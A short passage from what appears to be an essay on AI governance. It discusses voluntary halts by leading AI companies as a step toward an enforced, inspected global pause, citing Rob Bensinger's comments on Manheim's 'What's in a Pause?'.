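Voluntary halts might still be useful as a first step. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger argues that if the leading companies all suspended this work, they might gain years to set up an enforced global pause. He also thinks that relying on their word alone would eventually get us killed, because somebody would carry on in secret. We would learn much more about whether restraint can be enforced and later lifted if rival countries agreed to a halt of a year or more, let each other inspect it, and ended it on the terms they had set at the start.
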